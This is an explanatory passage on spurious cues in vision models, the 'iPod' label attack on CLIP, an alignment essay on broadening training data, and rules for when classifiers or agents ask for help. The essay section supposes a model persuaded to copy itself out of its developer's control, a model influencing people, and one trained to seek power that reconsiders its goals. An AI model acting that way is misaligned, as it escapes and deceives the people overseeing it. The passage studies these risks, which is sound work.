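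These scores alone don't prove that the models followed the background, since "waterbird" is an unusual category that a model may match poorly with some species. Zaazou and Thomas found more direct evidence in the models' internal representations. They pasted objects onto random backgrounds and compared the representation of each composite picture with the sum of the representations of its object and background. The similarity was 0.91 for a SigLIP 2 model and 0.82 for a comparable CLIP model, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The representations therefore retain a lot of information about the background, which a classifier can use.

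The researchers used the same property to develop a remedy. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the model's representations, which preserved the bird but left only a generic background. They then trained the model to give every version this average representation. With a simple classifier on top, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds exceeded 90 per cent, even though the classifier's training set had no counterexamples. They believe they are the first to achieve this.

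The method needs no labelled counterexamples, but its users must know that the background is irrelevant and where each object's edges are. It also used the same bird and background collections that Waterbirds was made from. A control model trained to classify the same composites did worse, so exposure to those pictures can't explain the whole gain.

Another of their experiments shows that a good score can mislead. When they replaced the average representations with two arbitrary ones, one for each category, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2 per cent on artificial pictures like those in training, but it fell to 11.7 per cent on real photographs. The model had learned to ignore the pasted backgrounds but had lost much of its ability to recognise real animals.

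Written words can also mislead these models. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This is the HappyFaces problem in a model trained on a huge dataset, although one old example doesn't show how often current models make such mistakes. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are also much smaller than the leading AI systems that now answer questions about pictures.

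### Broadening the training set for alignment

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on making AI systems pursue what people intend, argues that developers should train language models on a much wider range of decisions. A model that is helpful and harmless in small tasks may have learned a rule that fails when the stakes are higher. The essay suggests adding cases in which a user gives a convincing argument for copying the model out of its developer's control, or in which the model realises that it could influence people to run the world better.

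The essay compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. A network that has seen only forks with three to five tines may fail on one with six, so the training set should include such edge cases, and someone must decide how to label them. Developers should also vary details that should not matter, such as the length and setting of a request. In early work on drones, varying colours, textures and lighting in a simulator helped a network fly in real buildings. According to the essay, the cost should be low because a small share of such examples might be enough.

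The essay also gives an argument against its own proposal. Suppose a developer trains a model to seek power in most of its tasks, then trains it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. The added examples would then have given the developer false confidence. The essay notes that nobody knows much about what it means for a model to have a "true goal", and that little empirical work has tested the proposal directly.

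Broader data also can't settle every case, just as extra pictures of smiles couldn't. It is usually still worth collecting, but it shouldn't be the only remedy.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also pass a doubtful input to a person. Suppose a mistake costs 1, asking costs $c$, and the classifier gives its preferred answer a probability of $p$. Answering then has an expected cost of $1-p$, so it should ask whenever

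$$1-p>c.$$

If asking costs a twentieth as much as a mistake, the classifier should ask when it is less than 95 per cent sure.

This rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate on unfamiliar inputs, but in the example with background and tint they are badly wrong. When both spurious cues reverse, the classifier typically gives the wrong answer a probability of more than 99.999 per cent, so the rule would almost never trigger a query.

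The alternative is to measure how unfamiliar an input is, regardless of the classifier's confidence, and ask a person about the inputs this test flags. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of these questions can be unnecessary. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the test flags 90 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, a person will receive about 51 questions per 1,000 inputs, and about 50 of them will be unnecessary.

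The unfamiliar inputs that matter may also look ordinary. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues studied a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand wall during training, so a program could learn to reach the wall instead of the coin. They tested ways for the program to decide when to ask for help once the coin had moved. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations worked poorly. A simple rule, asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it, worked better.

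Plaut and other colleagues also tested language models that carry out tasks by themselves. When the models were told to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The drawback would be larger where stopping halfway does harm, as it would for a surgical robot.

Comparing several rules, as Lee, Yao and Finn do, can reduce the number of questions, because one answer may apply to all similar cases. If 10 per cent of 1,000 HappyFaces pictures have conflicting cues, a system that treats each conflict separately needs 100 answers, while one that has found all four rules needs two.
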